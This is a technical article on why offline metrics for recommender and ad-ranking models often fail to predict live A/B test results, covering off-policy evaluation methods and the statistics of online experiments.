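Chapelle chose the spread of rival bids that gave the best fit, which favored expected utility. The test also used only one pair of models. It shows that the metric can find the websites where a new model earns more, but not that it can pick the best of many models.

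Doubling every predicted CTR does less harm to a search engine that runs its own auction. Bing ranked ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted CTR, with an adjustable exponent on the CTR, so the doubling would leave the order the same. Errors that differ between ads can change the order. Suppose ad X has a bid of $1 and a true CTR of 4%, so it scores 0.04 with an exponent of 1. Ad Y has a bid of $5 and a true CTR of 0.5%, so it should score 0.025. If the model predicts 1% for Y, Y scores 0.05 and wins the slot. Bing then gets 0.5 clicks per 100 showings instead of 4. AUC does not change, because the model still gives X the higher CTR.

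Something like this may have happened to a model tested on Bing in *Predictive Model Performance* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2013). Its AUC was 8.6% higher than the old model's, but users clicked on 9.96% fewer ads per page of search results. The model overestimated CTR most for ads that people rarely clicked, which let poor ads displace better ones. Overestimating a popular ad did little harm because either model would probably have shown it.

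AUC also depends heavily on items that users would never be shown. In one of the paper's constructed examples, adding about nine million unclicked impressions at the bottom of the ranking raised AUC from 0.919 to 0.954, even though the model now overestimated that group's CTR tenfold.

The Microsoft researchers got a better forecast by rerunning past auctions with a new model's predictions and estimating clicks from the ads' history. For one model, the simulation predicted a 40% rise in clicks per page, and clicks per page rose 39% in the live test, while AUC had risen by just 0.2%. The researchers had also used the simulation to choose the auction settings, so the gain did not come from the new model alone.

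A model can rank items better and still fail a business requirement because it is poorly calibrated. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), which describes automated research on recommender models, includes a case in which a model with improved ranking needed its calibration repaired to meet such a requirement.

### The live system differs from the one tested

At Pinterest, a series of new models for predicting conversions from ads had 20% to 45% lower prediction error than the existing model in offline tests, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary of the company's own account. But in live tests, the cost per acquisition, which is what advertisers pay for each conversion, stayed the same or rose slightly.

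Cheng, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest checked the possible causes one at a time. They repeated the offline tests on new data, and the new model still outperformed the old one. To test for exposure bias, they raised the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to 70%. They expected its results to improve if the old model's larger share had been holding it back, but the results did not improve. Response times were no worse than before.

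The live system had two faults. One was that the model never received in service some of the information it had learned to rely on in training, such as the number of conversion visits to an advertiser's site over the past 1, 7, 30 and 90 days.

The other fault was a version mismatch. The model was a pair of networks, one for users and one for ads, like those that Instagram uses for retrieval. Offline tests used both networks from the same version, but in the live system a user's embedding could come from a newer version than the stored ad embeddings. Simpler models still performed fairly well, but some complex ones became noticeably less accurate. An offline comparison can therefore favour a complex model that does worse once versions are mixed.

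LinkedIn found similar problems when it rebuilt the ranker for its feed. Its engineers scored the same sessions offline and live, and found many bugs in the live system by looking into the differences.

### There is little left to gain

Fixing Pinterest's faults did not guarantee better results, because other stages of the ad system limited what the model could achieve. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of auction-winning ads that the model had passed to later stages. On some parts of the site, this share was already near its maximum. According to sysdesign-wiki, several new models had strong offline gains, but only the one or two that had raised this share did clearly better live.

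A model may already capture nearly all the business value available, which Booking.com's researchers call saturation of value. Suppose that 100 of a travel site's visitors would book if they found a suitable hotel, and the current model already helps 98 of them find one. Even a perfect model could raise bookings by only about 2%. Offline accuracy could still rise much further, for example if the model predicted more precisely which of the site's other visitors are just browsing.

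Old and new models also tend to agree more as both improve. A new model might correct a hotel's predicted chance of a booking from 70% to 80%, but if that hotel was already at the top, the user sees the same page. Booking.com's trials count only the users whom a change affects, so the more the models agree, the fewer users there are to test.

For example, suppose that 3% of visitors book, and that a new model raises this to 3.06% among visitors who get different results from it than from the old model. A test needs about 2.6 million of these visitors to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. On a site with a million new visitors a day, this takes 13 days if 20% of visitors get different results, but 52 days if only 5% do. The gain in total bookings also shrinks, from 0.4% to 0.1%.

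A live test that finds no gain may have missed a small one. At Airbnb, adding specially designed noise to the training data raised offline NDCG by about 1% but produced no statistically significant gain in the live test. Airbnb had previously detected differences in bookings between models whose NDCG differed by only 0.7%, so the test would probably have detected a useful gain, but it could have missed a smaller one.

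### The better model costs something else

More accurate models often need more computation, which can make users wait longer. Booking.com measured the effect of waiting separately from recommendation quality by adding artificial delays to its site. Increasing response time by about 30% reduced conversions by about 0.5%. At that rate, a model that would otherwise raise conversions by 0.5% gains nothing if it also makes the site 30% slower. Offline metrics miss this effect because no users are waiting for the results. Booking.com keeps its models fast by limiting their number of parameters and computing some predictions in advance.

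But a better model can also be faster. Airbnb replaced its ranker with one that processes the guest and the search once, instead of repeating the work for each home. Bookings rose by 0.6%, and the time to score the slowest 1% of searches fell by about a third. At the online shop Shopee, a new recommender called UniRec responded in 110 milliseconds, compared with 266 for the old multi-stage system, and orders rose by 4.76%, according to *UniRec* (2026). The test does not show how much of that gain came from better recommendations and how much from speed.

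Booking.com's researchers suggest that accuracy itself may put people off, because it can be unsettling when a site seems to know too much about what they want. They call this the "uncanny valley", a term that normally describes discomfort at robots that look almost human. This is the least well supported of their four explanations, since neither account of the paper gives a measured effect.

### Large generative recommenders

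UniRec is a generative recommender. It produces an item's code piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, instead of scoring items from a list. Many companies tested generative recommenders in 2026, and some found the same gap between offline and live results.

The clearest case comes from JD.com. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate codes for products that an existing ranker scored highly. The ranker's score was a proxy for what users wanted, and the model over-optimized it. The average score of the model's top ten items rose by 9%, but the share of test cases in which those ten included the item the user chose next fell from 11.01% to 10.39%. More of the generated codes also matched no real product.

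The engineers then combined this training with ordinary training on users' past choices. The ranker's score rose by 21%, enough to expect a clear improvement, but the share of correct top tens stayed almost the same, at 11.06%. In a two-week live test, click-through rate fell by 0.09% and time spent rose by 0.01%, and neither change was statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to exposure bias. The ranker was trained on products JD.com had already shown, so it could overrate popular products and underrate rare or new ones. When it reordered 50 candidates, it moved the correct item up by only half a place on average. With 128 candidates, which included more products unlike those in its training data, it moved the correct item down slightly.

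The final version used the ranker's score only when the generative model placed the correct item low and the ranker clearly separated that item from unrelated products. The share of top-ten lists containing the correct item reached 11.63%. In a live test, click-through rate rose by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, both statistically significant. The two versions ran in different weeks against different controls, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, agreement with users' actual choices was a better guide to the live results than the ranker's score.

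Another generative recommender, described in *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026), had better recall offline, but its gains in four live metrics were only 0.01% to 0.66%, and even the largest was of borderline statistical significance. Pinterest's engineers expected smaller gains live than offline because they kept the existing ranker downstream (*UniPinRec*, 2026).

*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day live test on the homepage of 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. The new model raised the value of sales by 25.3% compared with a traditional recommender, but by only 3.4% compared with an earlier generative one.

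| System | Compared with | Live change |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | Traditional recommender | Sales value +25.3% |
| | Earlier generative recommender | Sales value +3.4% |
| Shopee (*UniRec*) | Multi-stage recommender | Orders +4.76% |
| *Beyond Semantic IDs* | Older production ranker | Product engagement +0.66%, borderline significance |
| | Production system with item codes | Product engagement +0.29% |

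Replacing an old design at 1688 brought a large gain, and improving the new design brought a much smaller one, as would be expected with saturation. The results in *Beyond Semantic IDs* show that even replacing an older ranker may change little.

A team that judges models by clicks alone can also miss a real improvement. When JD.com upgraded the training of the recommender described in *OxygenREC-v2*, conversion rose by between 1.6% and 4.4% on its feeds and homepage sections, while click-through rate hardly changed.

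## Can logged data predict a business result before launch?

Unlike offline metrics such as NDCG, off-policy evaluation directly estimates a business metric, such as the number of clicks or sales a new system would have brought in if it had run in place of the old one. It needs only the old system's log, provided that system chose items partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice.

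### Reweighting the log

Researchers call any rule for choosing items a policy. Suppose a shop's home page has room for one product. The log comes from an old policy that shows item A with 80% probability and item B with 20%. Over 1,000 visits, it shows A 800 times and gets 40 clicks, and shows B 200 times and gets 20 clicks. Its CTR (clicks ÷ showings) is 6%. The shop wants to know what CTR it would have had with a new policy that shows B 90% of the time.

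Compared with what the new policy would have done, the log has too many showings of A and too few of B. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects this by giving every showing a weight:

w = (probability under the new policy) ÷ (probability under the old policy)

The weight is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for A and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for B. IPS multiplies each click by its weight and divides the total by the number of showings:

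(40 × 0.125 + 20 × 4.5) ÷ 1,000 = 95 ÷ 1,000 = 9.5%

The estimate is correct on average because the old policy's probabilities cancel. If μ(a) is the chance of a click on item a, the average weighted result is

Σ π_old(a) × [π_new(a) ÷ π_old(a)] × μ(a) = Σ π_new(a) × μ(a)

and the right-hand side is the new policy's true CTR.

With only two items, the shop could get the same answer from the items' click rates, since 10% of 5% plus 90% of 10% is 9.5%. IPS is more useful when the probabilities differ between users. If the old policy showed B mainly to people who like such products, B's overall click rate would overstate how often other users would click it. Weights based on each user's own probabilities correct for this.

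### Items the old system rarely showed

A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. Here it is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points if the shop ran the new policy for 1,000 visits. The estimate is noisier because it depends mostly on 20 clicks, each counted 4.5 times.

If the old policy had shown B only 1% of the time, or 10 times in 1,000 visits, each click on B would have a weight of 90 and add 9 percentage points to the estimated CTR. The estimate would be about 0.5% with no clicks on B, 9.5% with one and 18.5% with two. Even if B's true CTR is 10%, there is a 35% chance of no clicks in ten showings.

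If the old policy never showed B, the weight would require dividing by zero, and the log would have no clicks on B to reweight. The 1,000 showings of A would give an estimate of 0.5% whether B's true CTR was 1% or 50%. To avoid this, the old policy must have some chance of showing anything the new one might show. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) call this condition common support in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. A ranker that always shows its highest-scoring items fails this condition for all other items, so a company has to build some randomness into its live system before it can use IPS.

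The problem is much worse for lists, because there are about 9 billion ways to choose and order 5 products out of 100. Even a fairly random policy will rarely have shown the exact list that a new one would choose. The probabilities can also be hard to obtain. Airbnb's search system is so complex that engineers cannot easily work out how likely it was to display a given home (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*).

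### Clipping, self-normalisation and doubly robust estimation

Clipping reduces noise by capping every weight. If the cap is 2, a click on B counts as 2 clicks instead of 4.5, and the estimate becomes (40 × 0.125 + 20 × 2) ÷ 1,000, or 4.5%. The standard error falls by more than half, but the estimate is now lower than the old policy's 6%, so the shop would reject a policy that increases clicks by more than half. Clipping underestimates good policies the most, because it discounts clicks on the items that the new policy favours.

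Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of showings. This helps when chance gives an item more showings than its probability implies. Suppose the old policy showed B 220 times, with 22 clicks, and A 780 times, with 39 clicks. Ordinary IPS divides the weighted clicks, 103.9, by 1,000 showings and gives 10.4%. The weights add up to 1,087.5, so the self-normalised estimate is 103.9 ÷ 1,087.5, or about 9.6%. The method introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

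Engineers often combine clipping with dividing by the sum of the weights. In the original example, the clipped weights add up to 500, so dividing by 500 instead of 1,000 raises the clipped estimate from 4.5% to 9.0%. This assumes that the showings whose weights were too large would have performed like the rest.

Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts clicks. It averages the model's predictions for the new policy, then uses IPS to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts a CTR of 6% for A and 8% for B. The new policy's predicted CTR is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.8%. In the log, A got 8 fewer clicks than predicted and B got 4 more, so the correction is (−8 × 0.125 + 4 × 4.5) ÷ 1,000, or 1.7%. Adding the correction to the prediction again gives 9.5%. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the click model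 is correct.

The table compares the methods on the original log, assuming that the items' true CTRs are 5% and 10%.

| Method | Estimated CTR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 9.5% | 2.0 points |
| Clipped at 2 | 4.5% | 0.9 points |
| Self-normalised | 9.5% | 1.9 points |
| Clipped at 2 and self-normalised | 9.0% | 1.7 points |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect click model | 9.5% | 1.9 points |

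Even a perfect click model barely reduces the noise in an estimate when most of that noise comes from who happens to click. The model can predict that 10% of people will click on an item, but not which ones. In advertising, where perhaps one showing in a thousand leads to a click, a doubly robust estimate, which adds a click model to inverse propensity scoring (IPS), is almost as noisy as IPS alone.

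### Criteo's 39 A/B tests

The best evidence on how well these methods forecast live results comes from *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018), which compares off-policy estimates with 39 A/B tests of product recommendations at the advertising company Criteo. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations and used a business metric based on clicks.

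In one of these tests, the researchers looked for a clipping limit that would let them detect a 1% change. The noise was low enough only with a limit below 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias required a limit above 10²³. They chose 100 and tried to estimate the bias instead. They left out unclipped estimates, which were too noisy to support any decision. They also left out doubly robust estimates.

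Clipping with self-normalisation can still go wrong when groups of users differ. In an example from the paper, registered customers make up 10% of users and earn the company 10 each, while other users earn it 1 each, for an average of 1.9. A new policy raises the figure for registered customers to 12, so the true average becomes 2.1. But the new policy changes more of what registered customers see, so clipping removes 30% of the weight on their results and none of the weight on everyone else's. The self-normalised estimate is

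(0.1 × 12 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8

which makes the better policy look worse than the old one.

The researchers designed two estimators to avoid this. The piecewise estimator sorts the showings into groups with similar expected rewards and self-normalises within each group. The pointwise estimator makes a separate correction for each showing by sampling lists from the new policy to find out how much weight clipping would remove.

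| Estimator | Correlation with the live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipped and self-normalised | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Piecewise | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Pointwise | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The clipped estimator always underestimated the new policy, as in the shop example. Its correlation was negative because more of the tested policies had succeeded than failed. The 80% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.20, so the true correlation may be zero.

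The pointwise estimator was useful but far from a substitute for a live test. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.49 with live results, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those results, and 44% of the improvements it predicted were not real. Gilotte and colleagues consider such false alarms less serious than missed improvements. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary A/B test, while the company may never test a real improvement if the offline estimate misses it.

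The comparison also made forecasting somewhat easier than it would be in practice. The estimates used data from the control group of each A/B test, so the log and the live result covered the same period. Before a launch, a company has only older data, and its products and customers' demand may have changed since it was collected.

### Language models in place of users

A language model can read the description of an item that no user has seen, so it might help where the log has no data. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) gave language models a user's history and two lists of ten items, and asked which list the user would prefer. The items were songs from Spotify playlists or news articles. Language models can favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question six times, reversed the order of the lists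 for half of them, and took the majority answer.

The models' answers were compared with a score calculated from stored data, mostly from how much each user had interacted with the items. The highest agreement was 66%, but the model that achieved it also tended to prefer one of two identical lists.

The researchers then used a language model, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) and an off-policy method designed for lists to each rank six recommenders. They compared each ranking with scores that gave different weights to accuracy and diversity. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they agree on only half the pairs.

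| Method | When the score rewards accuracy | When the score rewards diversity |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Off-policy method for lists | 1.00 | −0.20 |

The language model's correlations stayed between 0.00 and 0.40 whatever the score rewarded. Bonin and colleagues emphasise this stability, but it doesn't show that the model's judgements were accurate. Even a correlation of 0.40 means agreement on only about 70% of pairs. None of these correlations was statistically significant with six recommenders, although the off-policy methods' reversal on diversity was significant in a comparison of 30. The study had no live test of which list real users preferred, and the researchers propose the method only for screening candidates.

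Other projects simulate whole visits and compare the results with live experiments. *SimUSER* (2025) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and a level of tiredness. It reports a higher correlation with the results of 55 past A/B tests than two earlier simulators achieved. *AlignUSER* (2026) also used 55 past tests, from a food recommendation platform. In a separate evaluation, it predicted the next action correctly 51% of the time, compared with 24% for SimUSER. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which places simulated users in a daily routine, also reports a comparison with 55 tests.

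The matching number suggests all three used the same tests, in which case the evidence comes from one platform. In SimUSER and AlignUSER, the live result was the average number of pages people visited. More visits may mean people enjoy browsing or can't find what they want, so a simulator that predicts page visits well may not predict orders well.

Some tests use only simulated users. *Beyond Relevance* (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to choose between recommendations with and without items from outside a user's usual interests. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) let simulated users who respond to images as well as text browse a sandbox built to resemble a real platform. Such tests can show how simulated users react to a change, but only a comparison with live results can show whether people react the same way.

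### Using off-policy estimates inside an A/B test

The same weights can make an A/B test less noisy. Suppose an old policy shows product X 90% of the time and Y 10%, while a new one shows X 90% of the time and Z 10%. An ordinary A/B test compares all the clicks in the two groups, including clicks on X. Both policies show X equally often, so any difference in clicks on X is due to chance.

An off-policy estimate pools the two groups and treats the A/B test as one policy that follows each of the others half the time. The weight for the difference between the policies is

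w = (π_new − π_old) ÷ (½π_new + ½π_old)

This is 0 for X, −2 for Y and +2 for Z, so clicks on X don't affect the calculation. If every product has a CTR of about 5%, the variance is roughly a tenth of that in the ordinary test, and the company needs about a tenth as many visits for the same precision. Common support is no longer a problem, because the test shows every product that either policy might choose.

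Three groups of researchers have developed versions of this method. In simulations, the version in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2025) cut variance by a factor of 19 when the policies were similar, but by only 1.1 when they were very different. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that a version with an added baseline never has a higher variance than the ordinary comparison if the probabilities are known. If a company has to estimate them, errors in the estimates can bias the result.

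Konishi and colleagues simulated A/B tests with the Kuaishou viewing data that Parajuli and colleagues also used. An ordinary A/B comparison needed 350 to 400 observations to keep the chance of choosing the worse policy to 5%, while their method needed 100 to 200. In a preliminary simulation, IPS using only the old policy's data chose the worse policy 9% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary comparison. The two policies were similar, and IPS estimated both from the same data, so a lucky run of clicks tended to raise both estimates and leave their order unchanged. IPS lost this advantage when the policies differed more.

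Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, go further by changing what users see during the test. Their system shows an item more often if the two policies being compared differ on it and if its results are hard to predict. In simulations, it needed 39% to 51% of the traffic of an ordinary test to reach the same accuracy. However, users see a mixture that neither policy would produce, so the test can't show how they would respond to weeks of either one.

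Airbnb has used a related method in its live search system to choose which rankers go on to a full A/B test. The method determines what each ranker would have shown and separates informative events from those that mostly add noise. Zhang and colleagues report that, for some metrics, it needs as little as a hundredth of the traffic of an A/B test.

| Work | Main result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Sakhi and colleagues | Variance 1.1 to 19 times lower | Simulated clicks |
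| Konishi and colleagues | Same error rate with a quarter to half of the data | Simulated tests on real viewing data |
| Jeunen | Variance never higher than in the ordinary comparison | Mathematical proof and simulations |
| Gupta and Maji | Same accuracy with 39% to 51% of the traffic | Simulated tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 100 times less traffic | Live searches at Airbnb |

### Which decisions the estimates can support

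Off-policy estimates are good enough to help a company choose which candidates to test live, especially when the candidates resemble the current system and the metric is an immediate response such as a click. Criteo's results suggest that a company should be lenient about which candidates it tests live, since even the best estimator missed about one in six real improvements.

Retention is much harder to estimate because it depends on a long series of recommendations, and the weight for the series is the product of the individual weights. If a subscriber sees 100 recommendations in a month and the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each of them, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few subscribers with weights this large would determine the estimate. Off-policy weights are no more useful inside an A/B test, because two policies that make the same choice 95% of the time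 have an 8% chance of making the same 50 choices, so few of their histories match.

These estimates also assume that people will react to an item as they did when the company collected the log, so the estimates would miss changes such as users growing bored, which Krauth and colleagues simulated.

A company has to collect some data on new items first, usually by showing them at random to a small share of users. This is more practical for large services. In the shop example, showing B in 1% of visits gave a standard error of 9 points after 1,000 visits, but after a million visits it would be about 0.3 points. The drawback is that some users see items the current model would not have chosen for them.

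## How does a live experiment decide which model is better?

An A/B test assigns users to models at random, so two large groups are alike in everything except the model. If clicks or orders then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference should come from the model. The team makes several of the most important choices before the test begins.

### Choosing the metrics and the groups

The team first chooses the metric it will use to decide whether to launch the new model. Some companies call this the North Star metric, and others call it the overall evaluation criterion. It may combine several quantities, such as revenue minus the cost of complaints. Choosing it in advance stops the team from picking whichever metric happens to rise. The team also chooses guardrail metrics, such as complaints or page speed, which must not get worse.

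A guardrail metric needs a different test from the deciding metric. The team sets a margin, such as a 2% rise in complaints, and passes the model only if the data rule out a larger rise. Checking that complaints show no significant rise is not enough, because a small test can easily miss real harm. For example, if the estimated rise is 1% and the 95% interval runs from −3% to 5%, the rise is not significant, but the model fails because the interval extends above 2%.

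Guardrails can also block good models. In simulations in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a guardrail designed for 80% power passed about 79% of harmless changes and 5% of changes that worsened the metric by the full margin. If five independent guardrails each pass 80% of harmless changes, only 33% of harmless changes pass all five. For 80% to pass all five, each guardrail must pass about 96%, which takes almost twice as many users.

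Most tests assign each user to one model, rather than assigning each visit separately. If the system chose a model at each visit, the same person would see both, and nobody could tell which one had led to a later purchase. The analysis also has to treat the user as the unit, because visits by the same person are not independent, and counting them as if they were makes a result look more certain than it is.

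### How many users a test needs

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives the usual rule for the number of users in each group:

n ≈ 16σ² ÷ d²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric across users, and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as buying, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of users who do it.

The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach significance 80% of the time, a real gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The standard error of the difference between two groups of size n is σ√(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors gives n = 15.7σ²/d², and 15.7 rounds up to 16.

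If 2% of users buy, a 1% relative gain raises that share to 2.02%. Then d is 0.0002, and n is 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0002², or about 7.8 million.

| Outcome | Relative gain to detect | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of users buy | 1% | 7.8 million |
| 2% of users buy | 0.3% | 87 million |
| 5% of users click | 1% | 3.0 million |
| 5% of users click | 2% | 0.8 million |

Gains of 1% are uncommon at companies that test a lot. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search ranking raised conversion by 6% in total over a year and a half, and that the average successful experiment added 0.3%. Few companies could detect a gain of that size using the simple rule.

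This is one reason teams use clicks instead of purchases. In this example, detecting the same relative gain takes fewer than half as many users with clicks as with purchases. New models also often change clicks more than purchases, and a gain twice as large takes only a quarter as many users to detect. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) notes that many experiments fail to move the North Star metric significantly, partly because it is not sensitive enough.

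### Getting more from the same users

Much of the noise in a test comes from differences between people that existed before it began. Some people watch videos for an hour a day and others rarely open the app, and chance may put more of the heavy users in one group. CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data", subtracts the part of each user's result that their past behaviour predicts:

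adjusted result = Y − θ(X − X̄)

Y is the user's result during the test, X is usually the same metric before the test, and X̄ is the average of X over all users. θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. If the average is 30 minutes a day and the slope is 0.8, someone who watched 60 minutes before the test and 56 during it gets an adjusted result of 56 − 0.8 × (60 − 30) = 32. Someone who went from 10 minutes to 12 gets 12 − 0.8 × (10 − 30) = 28. The gap between them shrinks from 44 minutes to 4. The adjustment does not favour either model, because neither could have affected what people did before the test.

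CUPED reduces variance by R², the share of the variation in results that past behaviour accounts for. Deng, Xu and colleagues report in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* that it cut variance by about 50% at Bing, so tests needed half as many users. The benefit can vary a lot even within one product. According to Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction*, it was equivalent to at most 5% more traffic for over 68% of metrics on one part of a product, but to over 20% more traffic for most metrics on another part. CUPED does little for new users, who have no history, and probably little for rare purchases, which past behaviour predicts poorly.

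Another way to reduce noise is to count only the users for whom the two models disagree, as Booking.com does. If a new model changes what 20% of users see and raises their conversion from 2% to 2.1%, the gain is 5% among those users but 1% overall. Detecting it takes 7.8 million users per group if the test counts everyone, but about 314,000 per group if it counts only the affected users. To find that many affected users, the company would need 1.6 million users per group, a fifth as many as in the test that counts everyone.

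The company can only tell who is affected by running both models for everyone. Both groups then wait equally long, which can hide the harm a slow model does. For models that affect only some visits, *150 successful machine learning models* describes a third group for which the system does not run the model. Comparing this group with users for whom the model runs but changes nothing shows the effect of the delay.

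Interleaving shows each user a single list that combines both rankers' choices. In one common version, the rankers take turns adding their highest-ranked item not yet on the list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. Suppose ranker A orders four films P, Q, R, S and ranker B orders them R, P, T, Q. A wins the first toss, so A adds P and B adds R. B wins the second toss, so B adds T and A adds Q. The user sees P, R, T, Q. If the user clicks R and T, B wins this search by two clicks to none. The coin tosses prevent either ranker from always getting the top position.

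Interleaving is more sensitive because a person who clicks a lot will tend to click on both rankers' items. The variance of a difference between two results is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Konishi and colleagues point out that the covariance term is zero in an ordinary A/B test because the two groups are independent. In an interleaved test, it is positive if users who click often click on results from both models. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between the models is four-fifths lower than it would be with zero covariance.

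According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026*, a report on a talk by a Booking.com engineer, the company uses interleaving only to choose candidate models, because interleaving can't measure how much a full launch would add to sales. Booking.com then confirms the candidates with A/B tests, which have typically run for two to four weeks.

### Checking the split

Before reading the result, the team checks that each group is the expected size. In a 50:50 test with a million users, chance typically moves each group's size by about 500 people. Even a split of 502,000 to 498,000 is four standard deviations from equal, and chance produces a gap that large only about once in 16,000 tests. Such a sample ratio mismatch usually means that a bug has misassigned users or lost some of their data. The missing users may differ from the rest, so the team can't trust the comparison until it finds the cause.

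The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, measured a 15% fall after rounding the corners of its donation box. Staff thought the fall was implausibly large and asked a statistician to investigate. The new version's share of the data, which should have stayed at 50%, had varied between 50% and 100%.

### Why a significant result can be wrong

If a new model has no effect, a test at the 5% level still shows a significant gain 2.5% of the time and a significant loss 2.5% of the time. The share of significant gains that are false can be higher than 2.5%, because it also depends on how many of the tested changes really work.

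InfoQ reports that fewer than 25% of Booking.com's experiments succeed. If 250 of 1,000 experiments test real improvements, tests with 80% power detect 200 of them. The other 750 produce about 19 significant gains by chance, so about 19 of 219 apparent winners, or 8.6%, are false. This is close to a best case, because the success rate is below 25% and many tests have less than 80% power. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer put Booking.com's success rate at 10%, and at that rate 22% of its apparent winners would be false.

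| Share of changes that really work | False winners with 80% power | False winners with 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (Microsoft) | 6% | 20% |
| 25% | 9% | 27% |
| 10% (Booking.com, Netflix) | 22% | 53% |
| 8% (Airbnb search) | 26% | 59% |

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* examines 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimates that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level came from changes with no effect. It also estimates that about 70% of all the changes tested had no effect.

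A company can reduce false winners by using a stricter threshold. If 10% of the tested changes are real improvements, a 1% level cuts the share of winners that are false from 22% to about 5%, but the test needs about 50% more users to keep its power. Repeating only the doubtful tests takes fewer users. Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team set its threshold at 0.01 and repeated tests with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10.

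Small tests also exaggerate the gains they find. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of web buttons and other elements raised click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues tested the idea on three websites with more than seven million users in total and found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The original test had about a 3% chance of detecting a 2% gain. A test that small can reach significance only if luck produces a huge difference, and Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a significant result would overstate a true 2% gain by a factor of about 28 on average.

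Stopping a test as soon as it looks good has a similar effect. A team that checks 20 times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result has about a 25% chance of a false positive in either direction, rather than 5%. KDnuggets' *A/B Testing Pitfalls* gives a similar figure from Optimizely, which sells testing software. The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the test in advance and analyse the results once, at the end. "Always-valid" methods let a team check as often as it likes, but require stronger evidence at each check.

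A planned analysis and an always-valid method can disagree about the same experiment. In the test of rounded buttons on SeaWorld Orlando's website, the planned analysis gave a p-value of 0.20, while Optimizely's always-valid method gave 0.08. This is surprising because always-valid methods are normally stricter. Optimizely's confidence figure had also gone up and down during the test. Its support staff attributed this to resets that happen when the software detects a drift in conversion rates. The researchers had chosen their method in advance, so they could not pick the lower p-value afterward.

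Checking many metrics also makes false gains more likely. If a model changes nothing, at least one of 20 independent metrics still has a 40% chance of showing a significant gain. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 removes most of these false gains but nearly doubles the required sample. With a single deciding metric, the team can treat a surprising rise in any other metric as an idea for the next test.

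A gain can also be real but temporary. People may click on a new kind of recommendation because it is unfamiliar, then lose interest once they get used to it. If the gain is 3% in the first week and 1% in the second, the two-week average is 2%, but the lasting gain may be 1% or less. Plotting the gain by the number of days since each user first saw the new model can reveal this novelty effect. Effects that take months to appear require longer tests or holdbacks.

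### When the groups affect each other

An A/B test is meant to predict what would happen if everyone had the new model. This works only if one group's model does not affect the other group. This is often not true of recommenders, because both models learn from the same log.

Suppose a video app's old model gives a tenth of its slots to new, untried videos. Proven videos get a 6% CTR and untried ones get 3%, so the old model averages 5.7%. A new model shows only proven videos and gets 6%. Its apparent 5% advantage in the experiment depends on the old model still showing new videos, because those showings identify the good ones. After a full launch, the app would stop trying new videos, the proven ones would grow stale, and CTR might fall below 5.7%.

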